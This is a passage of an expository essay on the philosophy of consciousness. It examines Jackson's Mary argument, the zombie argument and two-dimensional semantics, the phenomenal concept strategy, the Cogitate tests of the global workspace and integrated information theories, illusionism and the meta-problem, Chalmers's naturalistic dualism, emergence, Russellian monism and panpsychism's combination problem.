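Other physicalists grant that Mary acquires a new belief, but say that it is about a fact she already knew. A traveller may know that her train leaves at noon without knowing that it leaves now. When she looks at the station clock she learns something important, but the train's leaving now is the same fact as its leaving at noon. Similarly, Mary already knew that people who look at tomatoes are in a certain brain state, and after her release she can think of that state in a new way, as "this experience". Jackson's argument depends on the assumption that each new piece of knowledge is about a new fact, and these physicalists object that several pieces of knowledge can be about the same fact.

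The train example also shows the difficulty. The only thing the traveller didn't know was what time it was, and anyone could have told her. Chalmers points out that telling Mary who she is, where she is and what time it is would not help her know what red looks like. If she learns an old fact in a new way, that way must be quite unlike thinking of a time as "now".

#### Jackson's change of mind

Jackson himself later rejected the argument. A review of the essay collection *Phenomenal Concepts and Phenomenal Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls him "recently turned physicalist". In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) lists him with Dennett among the philosophers who use psychology to explain why people have mistaken intuitions about consciousness. Jackson holds that seeing red is representing an object as having a certain property, and that people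 mistake this property for a property of the experience itself. On this view, a physical account of how brains represent things would leave out nothing about the experience.

In the same collection, Torin Alter argues that Jackson's new answer does not work. Chalmers had already objected to explanations of this type. In the functional sense, a system represents a tomato as red if it responds to it in suitable ways. Neuroscientists may be able to explain that, but it does not include what Mary was missing. In another sense, to represent a tomato as red is to have an experience as of something red, and explaining this physically would first require solving the hard problem. Jackson's change of mind is therefore not decisive, since he still has to show that functional representation is all there is to seeing red.

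### Zombies

The zombie argument does without Mary's education. Imagine a physical duplicate of Ruth who wakes at three, holds her side, hesitates for ten minutes and telephones the doctor, but who feels nothing. Now imagine a whole world that is physically just like this one and in which nobody feels anything. In its simplest form the argument runs:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
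3. If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. So consciousness is not physical.

Calling zombies conceivable means that even ideal reflection would uncover no contradiction in the idea. Premise 3 follows from the definition of physicalism. As Kripke put the point, if God could have made a zombie world, then after making all the physical things in our world, he still had more to do to make it conscious.

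The zombie argument doesn't require zombies to exist, and Chalmers thinks they probably could not exist under the actual laws of nature. The argument doesn't require a complete absence of experience either. It would also work with a duplicate of Ruth who felt an itch where she felt a pain.

Dennett attacks premise 1. People who say they can imagine zombies tend to picture something like a sleepwalker. But Ruth's duplicate compares tonight's pain with last month's, tells the doctor that it is sharp, not dull, and may later complain that science cannot explain how it felt. Dennett thinks that anyone who imagines all these capacities in detail has imagined a conscious person. In his view, removing consciousness while leaving the capacities makes no more sense than removing a man's health while leaving every organ in perfect order. This is a useful warning against careless imagining, but as an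 argument it depends on the claim that consciousness, like health, is wholly a matter of function, which was the point in dispute over structure and function.

Other physicalists think zombies seem conceivable only because people know too little. Robert Van Gulick suggests that once scientists have a good explanation of consciousness, the idea of a zombie will no longer make sense. Other ideas have stopped making sense in this way, but it is hard to see what the missing explanation could contain. More detail about structure and function would seem to leave the same question open.

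### From conceivable to possible

The most popular answer in the PhilPapers survey was that zombies are conceivable but not possible. Water appears to be a precedent, since people can conceive that it is not H₂O, although this is impossible if Kripke is right.

Chalmers replies that even here the person is conceiving of something possible. In one possible world, the rivers and oceans contain a different liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water. Someone can think about this world in two ways. She can treat it as a candidate for the actual world, by supposing that chemists are badly mistaken and the liquid in our own oceans has always been XYZ. In that case water is XYZ, and "Water is not H₂O" is true. Or she can treat it as an alternative to the actual world, by taking it as settled that our water is H₂O and asking what would have been the case if XYZ had filled the oceans. The oceans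 would then have contained something other than water, so "Water is not H₂O" is false there. The central idea of two-dimensional semantics is that the truth of a sentence can depend on which world is actual as well as on which world the speaker is describing.

Chalmers proposes that whenever a statement is conceivable, some possible world makes it true when people treat that world as a candidate for the actual one. The proposal works for water, and also for heat, which Kripke used as another example. Chalmers then applies it to the statement that all the physical truths hold and nobody is conscious:

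1. The statement is conceivable.
2. So some possible world makes it true, treated as a candidate for the actual world.
3. If so, then either some world makes it true when treated as an alternative to the actual world, or Russellian monism is true.
4. If some world makes it true when treated as an alternative, physicalism is false.
5. So physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

Premise 3 relies on a difference between pain and water. A liquid can look and behave like water without being water, so whether "water" applies to the liquid in the XYZ world depends on how one treats that world. But anything that feels like pain is pain. A world that lacks consciousness on one way of thinking about it therefore lacks consciousness on the other way too.

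The physical half of the statement is less straightforward, because "mass" and "charge" may stand for whatever plays certain roles, much as "water" stood for whatever filled the oceans. If so, a world could match ours in all its physical roles while something of a different nature played them. If that difference is why nobody in that world is conscious, then consciousness in our world depends on the inner nature of matter, which physics does not describe. The argument does not rule out this view, which is called Russellian monism.

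A physicalist who finds zombies conceivable must reject premise 2. She must say that a principle that holds for water and heat fails for consciousness, and that a physical state makes pain unavoidable although even an ideal reasoner could not work out why. Chalmers calls such a connection a "strong necessity" and sees no independent reason to believe in any. Elsewhere in science, when a connection cannot be deduced from anything deeper, people call it a fundamental law, and laws connect distinct things. Chalmers therefore thinks physicalists have not justified calling this connection an identity.

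Papineau responds that identities never need explaining. It would be odd to ask why Cicero was Tully after learning that he was. Chalmers answers that people can at least deduce other identities from more basic facts, as Mary could deduce from inside her room that water is H₂O. Block and Stalnaker deny that people can deduce those identities this way.

Premise 2 is the weakest part of the argument. The evidence for it is a handful of well-studied cases, none of which involves thinking about one's own experience. Many physicalists think they have found a reason to expect thoughts about experience to behave differently. If they are right, these cases give the premise very little support.

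### Phenomenal concepts

A phenomenal concept is a concept of an experience that a person acquires by having that experience. Papineau says that most contemporary materialists accept such concepts and hold that they refer to ordinary material properties. They try to explain the gap by how people think about experience, so that they need not posit a gap in the world.

Brian Loar compared phenomenal concepts to a hiker's concept of a type of cactus that she can recognise as "one of those" without knowing any botany. A botanist might have a theoretical concept of the same plant, and neither person could tell by reflection that the two concepts refer to the same plant. But the hiker recognises the cactus by a further property, its look. If Mary also recognised her brain state by some further property, a dualist could say that this property is non-physical. Loar therefore held that Mary recognises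 the state directly, without relying on any further property.

*In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog 2012) explains how zombies could be conceivable even if physicalism were true. When Ruth thinks about water, it makes no difference which neurons carry the thought, provided they are connected with water in the right way. When she attends to her pain and thinks "this hurts", the pain is part of the thought, much as a quoted word is part of the sentence that quotes it. The concept refers to pain by containing a pain, not by describing it, so a reasoner could not deduce from the concept that a certain brain state must be pain, and could therefore conceive of that brain state without the pain.

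Balog also concludes that the dualist's step from what is conceivable to what is possible is not a priori, although it is meant to be. If people can coherently describe a purely physical world whose inhabitants face the same gap, then reflection alone cannot rule out that the step fails.

#### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers thinks no version of this strategy can work. For any special feature of human thought that the physicalist appeals to, he asks whether a physical duplicate of a human being could conceivably lack it.

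If we can conceive of the physical facts holding without the feature, then those facts leave it unexplained, just as they left pain unexplained, and the physicalist has moved the gap without closing it. If we cannot, then zombies have the feature too. But a zombie is not in our position with regard to consciousness. When a zombie Mary leaves her room, she does not learn what it is like to see red, since for her it is not like anything. A feature that both Marys share cannot explain why only one of them gains this knowledge. Chalmers concludes that the feature cannot both have a physical explanation and explain the gap.

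Balog replies that the dilemma gives no reason to reject the strategy beyond the original arguments that it was meant to answer. Her account of phenomenal concepts, on which a thought about pain contains the pain, helps to show why. A duplicate could conceivably lack this special feature if it is described in the language of experience, because one can conceive of a zombie whose thoughts contain no pain. But every duplicate has the feature if it is described in the language of neuroscience, as a thought's containing a certain neural state. If physicalism is true, these are two descriptions of one feature, though nobody could discover that by reflection, as the strategy predicts. Anyone who insists that the physicalist make it obvious is asking her to close a gap that she has already said cannot be closed.

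This reply works as a defence of physicalism, but it gives dualists no reason to abandon their view. They will say that the two descriptions pick out two features and that the physicalist has assumed otherwise. Balog accepts this and thinks that a priori considerations favour neither position. The positive case for physicalism must then rest chiefly on causal closure and on the simplicity of a world with one kind of fact.

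### What neuroscience adds

While philosophers argued about zombies, neuroscientists developed detailed theories of which brain processes accompany experience. For a long time, each laboratory mostly tested the theory it favoured. The Cogitate Consortium persuaded supporters of two rival theories to agree in advance on an experiment, each theory's predictions, and what would count as failure. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature*.

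According to global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene defends, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network, in which the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain is especially important. According to Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's power to influence itself, and the network responsible is probably towards the back of the brain. The consortium could not easily test these central ideas directly, so it tested each side's predictions about where and when the relevant brain activity would occur.

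The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to watch for a few targets, so only some of the categories mattered for the task in any block. This helped researchers separate brain activity related to seeing something from activity related to doing the task. Of the participants, 120 lay in a functional MRI scanner, 102 had the magnetic fields of their brains recorded, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Researchers who were committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

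| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person sees? | best at the back; adding the prefrontal cortex does not help | in the prefrontal cortex too | category in both places; orientation reliably only at the back |
| What happens while the image stays on? | activity at the back lasts as long as the image | brief prefrontal bursts when the image appears and disappears | some lasting activity at the back; a prefrontal burst at the start but not the end |
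| Which areas synchronise? | areas at the back, throughout | prefrontal and category-specific areas, briefly | no lasting synchrony at the back; brief prefrontal links on an exploratory measure |

The results conflicted with predictions of both theories. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted pair of bursts in the main analysis, although electrodes elsewhere did. At the back of the brain, only 25 of 657 electrodes tracked how long the image lasted. Information there about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even when the face was still in view. The most direct challenge to integrated information theory was the absence of the synchrony it predicted. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

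More tests are under way. The Cogitate Consortium's *Overview of COGITATE* describes a second experiment, in which participants play an absorbing video game while images appear in the background. Participants sometimes see an image and sometimes miss it, although it is equally visible each time. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for testing the same theories in monkeys and mice.

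Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports that Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen argued in the journal *Neuron* that grand theories of consciousness have not proved useful. Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, who both worked on the Cogitate study, argue in The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) that the field is stuck because everyone assumed waking experience was a continuous stream.

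Suppose one theory passes every test, and researchers can tell from a scan exactly what a person is experiencing. Dennett would say they had explained consciousness, provided the theory also accounted for everything people do and report. Balog could say they had found the brain states to which phenomenal concepts refer. Chalmers, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, could say they had found the laws that connect brain states with experience. All three would expect the same scans. Researchers learn what participants experience from what they say and do, and a zombie in the scanner would press the same buttons and produce the same images.

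Defining consciousness as the broadcast of information across the brain makes it a functional property, and this definition would have to be defended against the Mary and zombie arguments, like any other functional definition. Neuroscientists could challenge physicalism in another way, by finding nerve cells that fired without a sufficient physical cause. The Cogitate experiments did not look for such cells.

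## Illusionism about consciousness

Illusionists deny that Ruth's pain has a felt quality, whereas most physicalists accept that it does and try to show that this quality is physical. According to illusionists, Ruth is in a brain state that makes her wince, worry and reach for the phone, and when she introspects, she mistakenly believes that this state also has a simple, private feel. They think nothing has such a feel, so physicalists have to explain why she believes in it instead of finding a place for it in the physical world.

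Keith Frankish's *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016) introduces the view by comparing consciousness with psychokinesis. Suppose someone appears to move objects by thought alone. Scientists could revise physics to include psychic forces, explain the movements by known forces such as electromagnetism, or look for the trick. Illusionists take the third approach to consciousness.

### What illusionists deny

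Frankish calls the supposed felt qualities of experiences "phenomenal properties", and he holds that nothing has them. Experiences have only "quasi-phenomenal" properties, which are physical properties that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. Quasi-phenomenal redness, for example, is whatever physical property usually makes people think that their experience has a reddish feel. It may be a messy combination of features that introspection represents as a single simple quality.

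Daniel Dennett compared consciousness to the desktop on a computer screen. People can delete a file by dragging an icon to a picture of a bin, although nothing inside the machine resembles a bin. The comparison is imperfect because Dennett thought the brain had no inner screen and no inner user. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, Dennett (2018) proposed replacing the hard problem with a "hard question": once some content reaches consciousness, "then what happens?" He expected the answer to explain how the brain produces the convictions that mislead people about consciousness.

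Illusionists can accept that Ruth is in pain in the everyday sense. *Are Feels Real?* quotes Frankish as writing that people's lives are full of conscious experiences, including pain, and that illusionists reject only a theory of what these experiences are. *Quining qualia again. Ten reasons* (Manzotti and Perconti, 2026) similarly recommends giving up the classical concept of qualia, or felt qualities, without denying that experiences occur.

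Paul and Patricia Churchland defended the more sweeping view that everyday talk of beliefs and desires belongs to a false theory of the mind, which neuroscience may replace. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) contrasts this eliminativism with Frankish's position that the experiences exist but people misdescribe them. An illusionist also appeals to beliefs, since the illusion is at least partly a false belief Ruth has about her pain.

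Many physicalists hold a milder view, which Frankish calls "weak illusionism". They say that introspection wrongly presents the feel of pain as private or impossible to describe, but that the feel itself is real. Frankish doubts that this position is stable. He asks what is left of the feel, beyond the brain's tendency to represent one, once the physicalist has denied that it is private or indescribable. Balog could answer that phenomenal concepts refer to a feel without describing it, so nobody should expect a description of what is left.

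Derk Pereboom proposes a weaker view than Frankish's, the "qualitative inaccuracy hypothesis", on which introspection may represent experiences as having qualitative natures they lack. He compares introspection to colour vision, which arguably presents a tomato's redness as a surface quality resembling the viewer's sensation, although the tomato has no such quality. People can check their vision by changing position or using instruments, but they cannot check introspection in these ways, which may be why they find it harder to believe that introspection is inaccurate. Pereboom argues only that the hypothesis is an open possibility, and he need not deny that phenomenal properties exist, because he uses the term for whatever introspection detects. Even the possibility matters, because an opponent of physicalism who relies on how red seems to Mary must assume that introspection shows her what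 the experience is really like.

### The meta-problem

Ruth may later say that no brain scan could capture how much it hurt. Her remark is behaviour, and presumably it has causes in her brain. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), Chalmers asks why people think consciousness poses a hard problem. He counts this meta-problem among the easy problems, because a solution would explain only what people say and judge. Realists about phenomenal consciousness face it as much as illusionists do.

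Chalmers uses the term "problem intuitions" for dispositions to judge, for example, that consciousness is hard to explain, that it is not physical, or that zombies are conceivable. "I am in pain" does not express a problem intuition, since someone can say it without finding anything puzzling.

There are several proposed solutions. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano expects the brain's model of itself to be somewhat inaccurate, as all its internal models are. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) attributes puzzlement about consciousness to an inflated expectation that people could perfectly understand themselves or each other.

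Chalmers also uses the meta-problem to test scientific theories. If some mechanism is the basis of consciousness, it should help explain why people judge that they are conscious. Integrated information theory does badly on this test. According to the theory, a computer simulation of a conscious brain could make all the same reports with no integrated information, so integration seems not to be essential to producing them. Global workspace theory does better, because people can plausibly report only information that the brain has broadcast, but broadcasting does not explain why they find consciousness puzzling.

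White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that work on the meta-problem will help with the hard problem. Defenders of each main position on consciousness can give their own account of the reports, and White sees no way to decide which account is correct.

### The debunking argument

If every sighting of a UFO turns out to have been of a weather balloon, the sightings are no longer evidence of a UFO. Chalmers constructed a similar argument about consciousness, though he rejects its conclusion:

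1. There is a correct explanation of people's beliefs about phenomenal consciousness that is independent of phenomenal consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So people's beliefs about phenomenal consciousness are not justified.

Dualists who accept causal closure have difficulty rejecting premise 1. Frankish points out that zombies would talk about their experiences with as much conviction as anyone else, and we could explain what they said without phenomenal properties.

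A realist can reply that consciousness carries out the processes that produce our beliefs about consciousness. Chalmers calls this view "realizationism" and has some sympathy for it. A programmer can explain what a computer does without mentioning silicon, although silicon carries out the computation. Similarly, a psychologist's explanation might be correct but incomplete if it leaves out consciousness. Chalmers admits that a worry remains, since the structure of the processes may seem to explain the beliefs regardless of what carries out the processes.

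Physicalists such as Papineau have a simpler reply to premise 1. If pain is a brain state, and that state helps to cause Ruth's belief that she is in pain, then the explanation of that belief is not independent of pain. This reply works if physicalists are right that pain is a brain state. Frankish would then ask whether the brain state has the felt quality that Ruth believes it has, which brings the argument back to his dispute with weak illusionists.

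Other realists reject premise 2. Laws of nature might connect the brain states that cause beliefs about pain with pain itself, which would make those beliefs reliably true. But unless some deeper principle explained the connection, the truth of the beliefs would look like a coincidence.

Realists can also say that the beliefs are not justified by their causes. Chalmers has defended the view that people are directly acquainted with their experiences. Frankish objects that Ruth cannot think about her pain, remember it or tell the doctor about it unless her brain represents it, and representations can be wrong. Her thoughts would therefore lack whatever certainty acquaintance provides. Balog's account may seem to avoid this objection because it makes the pain part of the thought. Frankish replies that putting iron filings into a representation would not make it represent iron. Balog therefore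 needs to explain why the thought is about the pain it contains.

Even if both premises are true, the argument shows only that the beliefs are unjustified. Someone with no good reason to think the number of stars is even should not conclude that it is odd. To reach illusionism, Frankish adds that when something resists physical explanation and is detectable only from one perspective, the simplest explanation is that it is illusory. Realists reply that the feel of pain is part of the evidence, so leaving it out does not make a theory better.

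### Whether other people are puzzled

Chalmers assumed that problem intuitions were widespread but acknowledged that there was little research on the question. Díaz, in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, describes an earlier study by Gottlieb and Lombrozo, who asked people whether science would one day fully explain various phenomena. Participants were less confident about phenomena involving subjective experience. Even so, the average answer for most of these phenomena was that science would fully explain them.

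Díaz then ran four online studies about pain. In one, 58 people read that every pain involves activity in a particular brain region, and that every sample of water is H₂O. Eighty-one per cent agreed that the brain activity fully explained the properties of pain, and 79 per cent agreed that the feeling of pain was just that activity. Their ratings for water did not differ significantly from their ratings for pain. Another 64 people gave similar answers about pain whether or not they had first read about the science, but they agreed more readily about water.

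Agreement fell to 47 and 57 per cent among 60 people who read that the relation between pain and brain activity remained controversial. In the last study, 119 people rated statements for and against a gap between pain and brain activity. On a combined score, 41 per cent leaned towards a gap and 48 per cent against. People who thought well of the science were less likely to see a gap. Scores on a test of reflective thinking and a questionnaire about attention to one's feelings made no significant difference.

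Díaz concludes that problem intuitions are not widespread and that, where they arise, they have little to do with consciousness itself. The second conclusion is doubtful. The questionnaire included statements such as "I can feel close to someone, even in moments of silence", which hardly measure how well a person knows what pain is like. The large effect of wording also suggests that many participants had no settled view.

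People show even less sign of seeing a hard problem when they answer open questions. Graziano and Christian, in *Consciousness*, asked 202 people to describe consciousness in their own words. Eighty-nine per cent described it as having or taking in mental content, for example by being aware of something. Only 16 per cent mentioned subjective feeling, 10 per cent described something beyond the physical world, and nobody mentioned the hard problem. Graziano and Christian point out that people might still accept ideas they do not volunteer.

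Other researchers have tested how people react to the philosophers' thought experiments. Berent (2023), in *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, reports five experiments on experiences like Mary's first sight of colour. The more people thought an experience was anchored in the body, the more transformative they judged it. One would expect the opposite if Mary's story impressed them because colour experience seemed non-physical. But an experience can transform someone without teaching her a new fact, so the results bear more on the story's appeal than on Jackson's argument. Fischer and Sytsma's *Zombie Intuitions* reports that people's judgments about a physical duplicate depend partly on whether the researchers call it a "zombie" or a "duplicate".

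*Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness*, the 2025 survey that compared consciousness with digestion, found that people who believed more strongly in an immortal soul gave more non-physicalist answers about consciousness. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (2026) found that, among the researchers it covered, philosophers were disproportionately likely to favour illusionist theories.

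Irvine argues that these differences challenge realists, who have to explain why, if consciousness causes the puzzlement, some conscious people don't feel it. Illusionists who say that evolution built the illusion into everyone also have to explain the variation. Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, doubts that people are generally under such an illusion. But most of these studies asked whether consciousness was physical or explicable, and a person could wrongly believe that her pain has a simple inner quality without ever wondering how to explain it.

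### Whether an illusion is itself an experience

The most common objection to illusionism is that there cannot be an illusion of experience without experience. A drawing can look like an impossible triangle when no such triangle exists, but if it seems to Ruth that she is in agony, she is in agony. The American philosopher John Searle said that, for consciousness, "the existence of the appearance is the reality".

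Frankish replies that "seems" has two meanings. If seeming to be in agony means having an experience that feels like agony, the objection is trivially correct. But illusionists mean that Ruth's brain represents her as being in a state with an agonising feel. Just as a belief about thunder does not need to be loud, that representation does not need a feel of its own.

Chalmers is a realist, but he agrees that the reply is coherent. He gives the example of people who think they see the whole visual field in detail. They are wrong about their experience, and their mistake can be a false judgment rather than a further experience. Kim and Chong (2026), in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, question how common this mistake is. They cite studies in which people reported only partial experiences when the answer options allowed it, and noticed that their vision was less sharp away from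 the centre. The example still shows how such a mistake is possible, though being wrong about how much one sees is very different from being wrong about having any phenomenal experience.

Illusionists also need to explain how the brain represents a property that nothing has. Ghosts are an easier case, because people can build the idea of a ghost from familiar ideas. Frankish suggests that people combine a general idea of a simple inner quality with an ability to recognise particular brain states. Similarly, someone at a séance might point at muslin and say "that kind of ectoplasm". Frankish offers only a sketch and accepts that a full theory will be difficult.

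Chalmers thinks there is a better objection. G. E. Moore claimed to prove that there is an external world by pointing to his own hands, and Chalmers argues in the same spirit:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If illusionism is true, nobody feels pain.
3. So illusionism is false.

Frankish can reject premise 2, since he accepts that people feel pain in the everyday sense. Chalmers answers that it is obvious to someone in pain that it hurts in the phenomenal sense, and illusionists deny that it does. He thinks they should admit to denying something that seems undeniable.

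Illusionists predict that everyone will find premise 1 obvious, so they do not accept its obviousness as evidence. Chalmers replies that his evidence is the pain itself, not the premise's obviousness. In *How can you be so sure?* (2022), François Kammerer argues that the crucial premise lacks the support the argument needs. Ruth is surely entitled to be more confident that it hurts than that simpler theories are more likely to be true, but it is less clear that her confidence should extend to a philosopher's account of what hurting involves.

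Illusionism also faces a moral objection. Balog (2023) argues in *The Abolition of Phenomena* that it undermines its supporters' own moral concerns, because if there is nothing it is like to suffer, it is hard to see why suffering matters. Frankish (2024) responds in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* that such critics wrongly take illusionists to be denying consciousness itself. He can say that pain matters because of what it does to the person who has it, but Balog will think this leaves out the worst part of pain, which is how it feels.

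### Why the illusion is so hard to believe in

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. People who measure the lines still see a difference, but they have no trouble believing the lines are equal. Frankish expects the illusion of phenomenal consciousness to persist in the same way after someone accepts illusionism.

Kammerer points out that illusionism meets much stronger resistance than claims about other illusions. Many people find it absurd, and the philosopher Galen Strawson, as Frankish reports in IAI's *The demystification of consciousness*, called it "the silliest claim ever made". Kammerer therefore demands that illusionists explain why this illusion is so much harder to accept. Explaining why people believe in phenomenal properties would not be enough, because people who believed that the sun went round the earth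 could still understand the suggestion that it did not.

Kammerer himself proposes that people have an innate, simplified theory of mind in which an illusion is a misleading experience. This works for the two lines, since people can think of experiencing the lines as unequal when they are equal. But when people try to think of consciousness as an illusion, they think of an experience occurring when there is no experience, which is a contradiction. If Kammerer is right, illusionism seems absurd because of how people conceive of illusions. Realists can accept this psychological account and add that the innate theory is correct, because illusions do involve experience.

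## Property dualism, Russellian monism and panpsychism

Someone who is convinced that pain has a feel, and who accepts the zombie argument against physicalism, can still hold that pain is part of nature by accepting that more exists than physicalists think. Descartes added immaterial minds. Most dualists today are property dualists, who think that there is only one kind of thing, but that some things, such as human brains, have experiences as well as physical properties. Russellian monists try to locate experience in the inner nature of matter, a view that the zombie argument does not rule out.

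### Naturalistic dualism

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) compares experience to electromagnetism. Maxwell and others could not explain electrical and magnetic effects in mechanical terms, so they accepted electric charge and electromagnetic forces as basic and looked for the laws that govern them. Chalmers likewise proposes to treat experience as a basic feature of the world, alongside mass, charge and space-time. He calls this position "naturalistic dualism".

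Basic features come with basic laws, so Chalmers expects psychophysical laws that specify which experience accompanies each kind of physical process. Nobody could deduce these laws from physics, but they would be consistent with it. They would not explain why there is any experience at all, but Chalmers replies that physicists do not explain why there is any matter.

The comparison with Maxwell is imperfect. Physicists accepted electromagnetic fields because fields explained movements that anyone could observe, such as the swing of a compass needle near a wire. Chalmers's laws explain no movements, since he assumes that physical laws already cover them all. He replies that experience is itself one of the things that need explaining, known to people from their own case, and not something he postulates to explain something else. His dualism therefore depends heavily on the arguments against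 physicalism, because it makes no new predictions about behaviour that could support it independently.

One of the candidate principles Chalmers suggests is structural coherence, according to which the structure of a person's experience matches the structure of the information that her brain makes available for report and for the control of action. For example, the colours people experience vary in hue, saturation and brightness, and the visual system analyses light along three axes. A researcher who accepted this principle could learn something about a bat's experience from its brain, but not everything, because two people's experiences might have the same structure even if one saw red where the other saw green.

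The principle of organisational invariance implies that a silicon copy of Ruth's brain, with a chip for every neuron and the same pattern of causes and effects, would have the same experiences as Ruth. Chalmers argues for it by supposing instead that the copy would see blue where she sees red. Engineers could turn one brain into the other by replacing a few neurons at a time. Somewhere along the way there would be two systems that differed in less than a tenth of their parts but had different experiences. Now suppose the engineers install both versions of the differing section in one head, with a switch between them. Whenever someone flips the switch, a tomato changes from looking red to looking blue, or back. But the two circuits do exactly the same job, so the person thinks and says just what she would have otherwise, and never notices the change.

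Chalmers considers this logically possible but too implausible to accept. John Searle, who thinks consciousness may depend on a particular biology, rejects the conclusion. He could reply that a dualist has already separated experience from everything the brain does, and so has little basis for assuming that people would notice if their experience changed.

These two principles apply only to complicated systems, so Chalmers also looks for a more basic one. He suggests that information has both a physical aspect and an experiential one. He uses "information" to mean differences between physical states that affect what happens next. Even a thermostat has information in this sense, and Chalmers is willing to consider that it might have a very simple experience. He admits that the proposal is more of an idea than a theory. It would also be hard to test, because researchers cannot observe other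 people's experiences and would have to choose between rival laws partly by their simplicity.

If physical laws already account for everything Ruth's body does, her pain seems to play no part in her picking up the phone. Epiphenomenalists accept this and hold that brain states cause experiences but experiences have no physical effects. Chalmers thinks their view is coherent. If natural selection favoured certain kinds of brain, for instance, the psychophysical laws would have produced experiences as a by-product. But he finds the view inelegant because it connects experience so loosely with the rest of nature.

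Interactionists instead deny causal closure, and some of them appeal to quantum mechanics. In the textbook version of the theory, a particle can be in a combination of two positions until a measurement "collapses" it into one. Physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement, so an interactionist can propose that conscious observation causes the collapse. Chalmers points out that hypotheses about collapse differ slightly in their predictions, but the differences are too small to measure at present. Other interpretations of quantum mechanics give observers no special role, and some have no collapse.

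### Weak and strong emergence

Scientists and philosophers often say that consciousness "emerges" from the brain. Chalmers (2002) warns in *Varieties of Emergence* that the word has two quite different meanings.

A phenomenon is weakly emergent if it is unexpected given a system's basic rules, but someone could in principle deduce it from them. One example comes from the Game of Life, which uses a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off comes on if exactly three are. None of these rules is about movement, yet a pattern of five squares called the "glider" reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Anyone could work this out from the rules with pencil and paper.

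A phenomenon is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it even from complete knowledge of the lower-level facts. In that case, new basic properties or powers appear when matter reaches a certain level of complexity, and new basic laws connect them with lower-level ones. C. D. Broad believed in such laws in the 1920s. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear example of strong emergence.

Physicalists can welcome weak emergence, because it shows how simple ingredients can produce surprising results, but they have to reject strong emergence. Epiphenomenalists believe in a strongly emergent quality that has no power over matter. There would also be a strongly emergent power if particles in complex brains moved in ways that nobody could predict from the laws governing them elsewhere. Many interactionists believe in both the quality and the power.

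### From what matter does to what it is

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell drew attention to something that physicists leave out of their descriptions. Russellian monists build on his observation as follows:

1. Physicists describe what matter does, but not what it is in itself.
2. Something must have these dispositions to act, and it must have a nature of its own.
3. Experience is the only such nature that people know directly.
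4. So perhaps experience, or something from which experience is built, is the nature that physicists leave undescribed.

Lewtas (2014), in *Physicalism and the Intrinsic Nature of Consciousness*, gives a reason to accept premise 1. Scientists learn about things through their effects on the senses and on instruments, and anything new they postulate must be able to cause the effects they have observed. They therefore describe mass as a tendency to resist acceleration, and charge as a tendency to attract and repel. Even the physicalist David Armstrong complained that such properties "show a distressing tendency to dissolve into relations". The philosopher Philip Goff compares doing physics to playing chess without knowing what the pieces are made of.

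Premise 2 is less secure. Some philosophers think an electron is nothing more than a bundle of tendencies to affect other things, and that those other things are bundles of tendencies too. Critics find it hard to see what there would be in such a world for the tendencies to affect. That makes the world hard to imagine, but nobody has derived a contradiction from the view. Chalmers points out that Russellian monists need only the weaker claim that matter may have an inner nature, which still leaves room for their hypothesis.

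Illusionists reject premise 3 because they do not think introspection reveals the nature of anything. Balog could also reject it, since she holds that phenomenal concepts pick out pain without describing its nature.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is only a hypothesis. It is attractive mainly because it explains both what has the dispositions that physicists describe and where experience fits into the physical world. It also gives experience a causal role, since if charge is in itself a form of experience, then experience is what attracts and repels. But the only matter whose inner nature anyone claims to know is in living brains, which are a tiny and unusual sample of the matter in the universe.

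Russellian monists disagree about what this inner nature is. Panpsychists think the basic constituents of matter have experiences, so there is something it is like to be an electron, though presumably something extremely simple. Panprotopsychists find conscious electrons too hard to believe in. They think the basic constituents have "protophenomenal" properties, which are not experiences themselves but make up experiences when enough of them combine in the right way.

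Panprotopsychism sounds more sensible, but nobody can say what a protophenomenal property is like. Chalmers doesn't think this ignorance is a reason to reject the view. His argument about structure and function counts only against ordinary physical properties. Still, panprotopsychists have so far said only that there is some property that would solve the problem, much as McGinn did with his property P.

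### The combination problem

In 1890 the American psychologist William James imagined taking a sentence of twelve words and giving one word to each of twelve men. Each man thinks of his word as hard as he can. However closely they stand together, nobody is thinking the whole sentence.

Ruth's brain contains a vast number of particles, and according to panpsychists each has its own simple experience. But Ruth also has a single experience that includes the pain, the dark room and her worry about calling the doctor. Panpsychists have to explain how the particles' experiences add up to hers. *The combination problem for panpsychism* distinguishes versions of the problem that concern subjects, qualities and structure.

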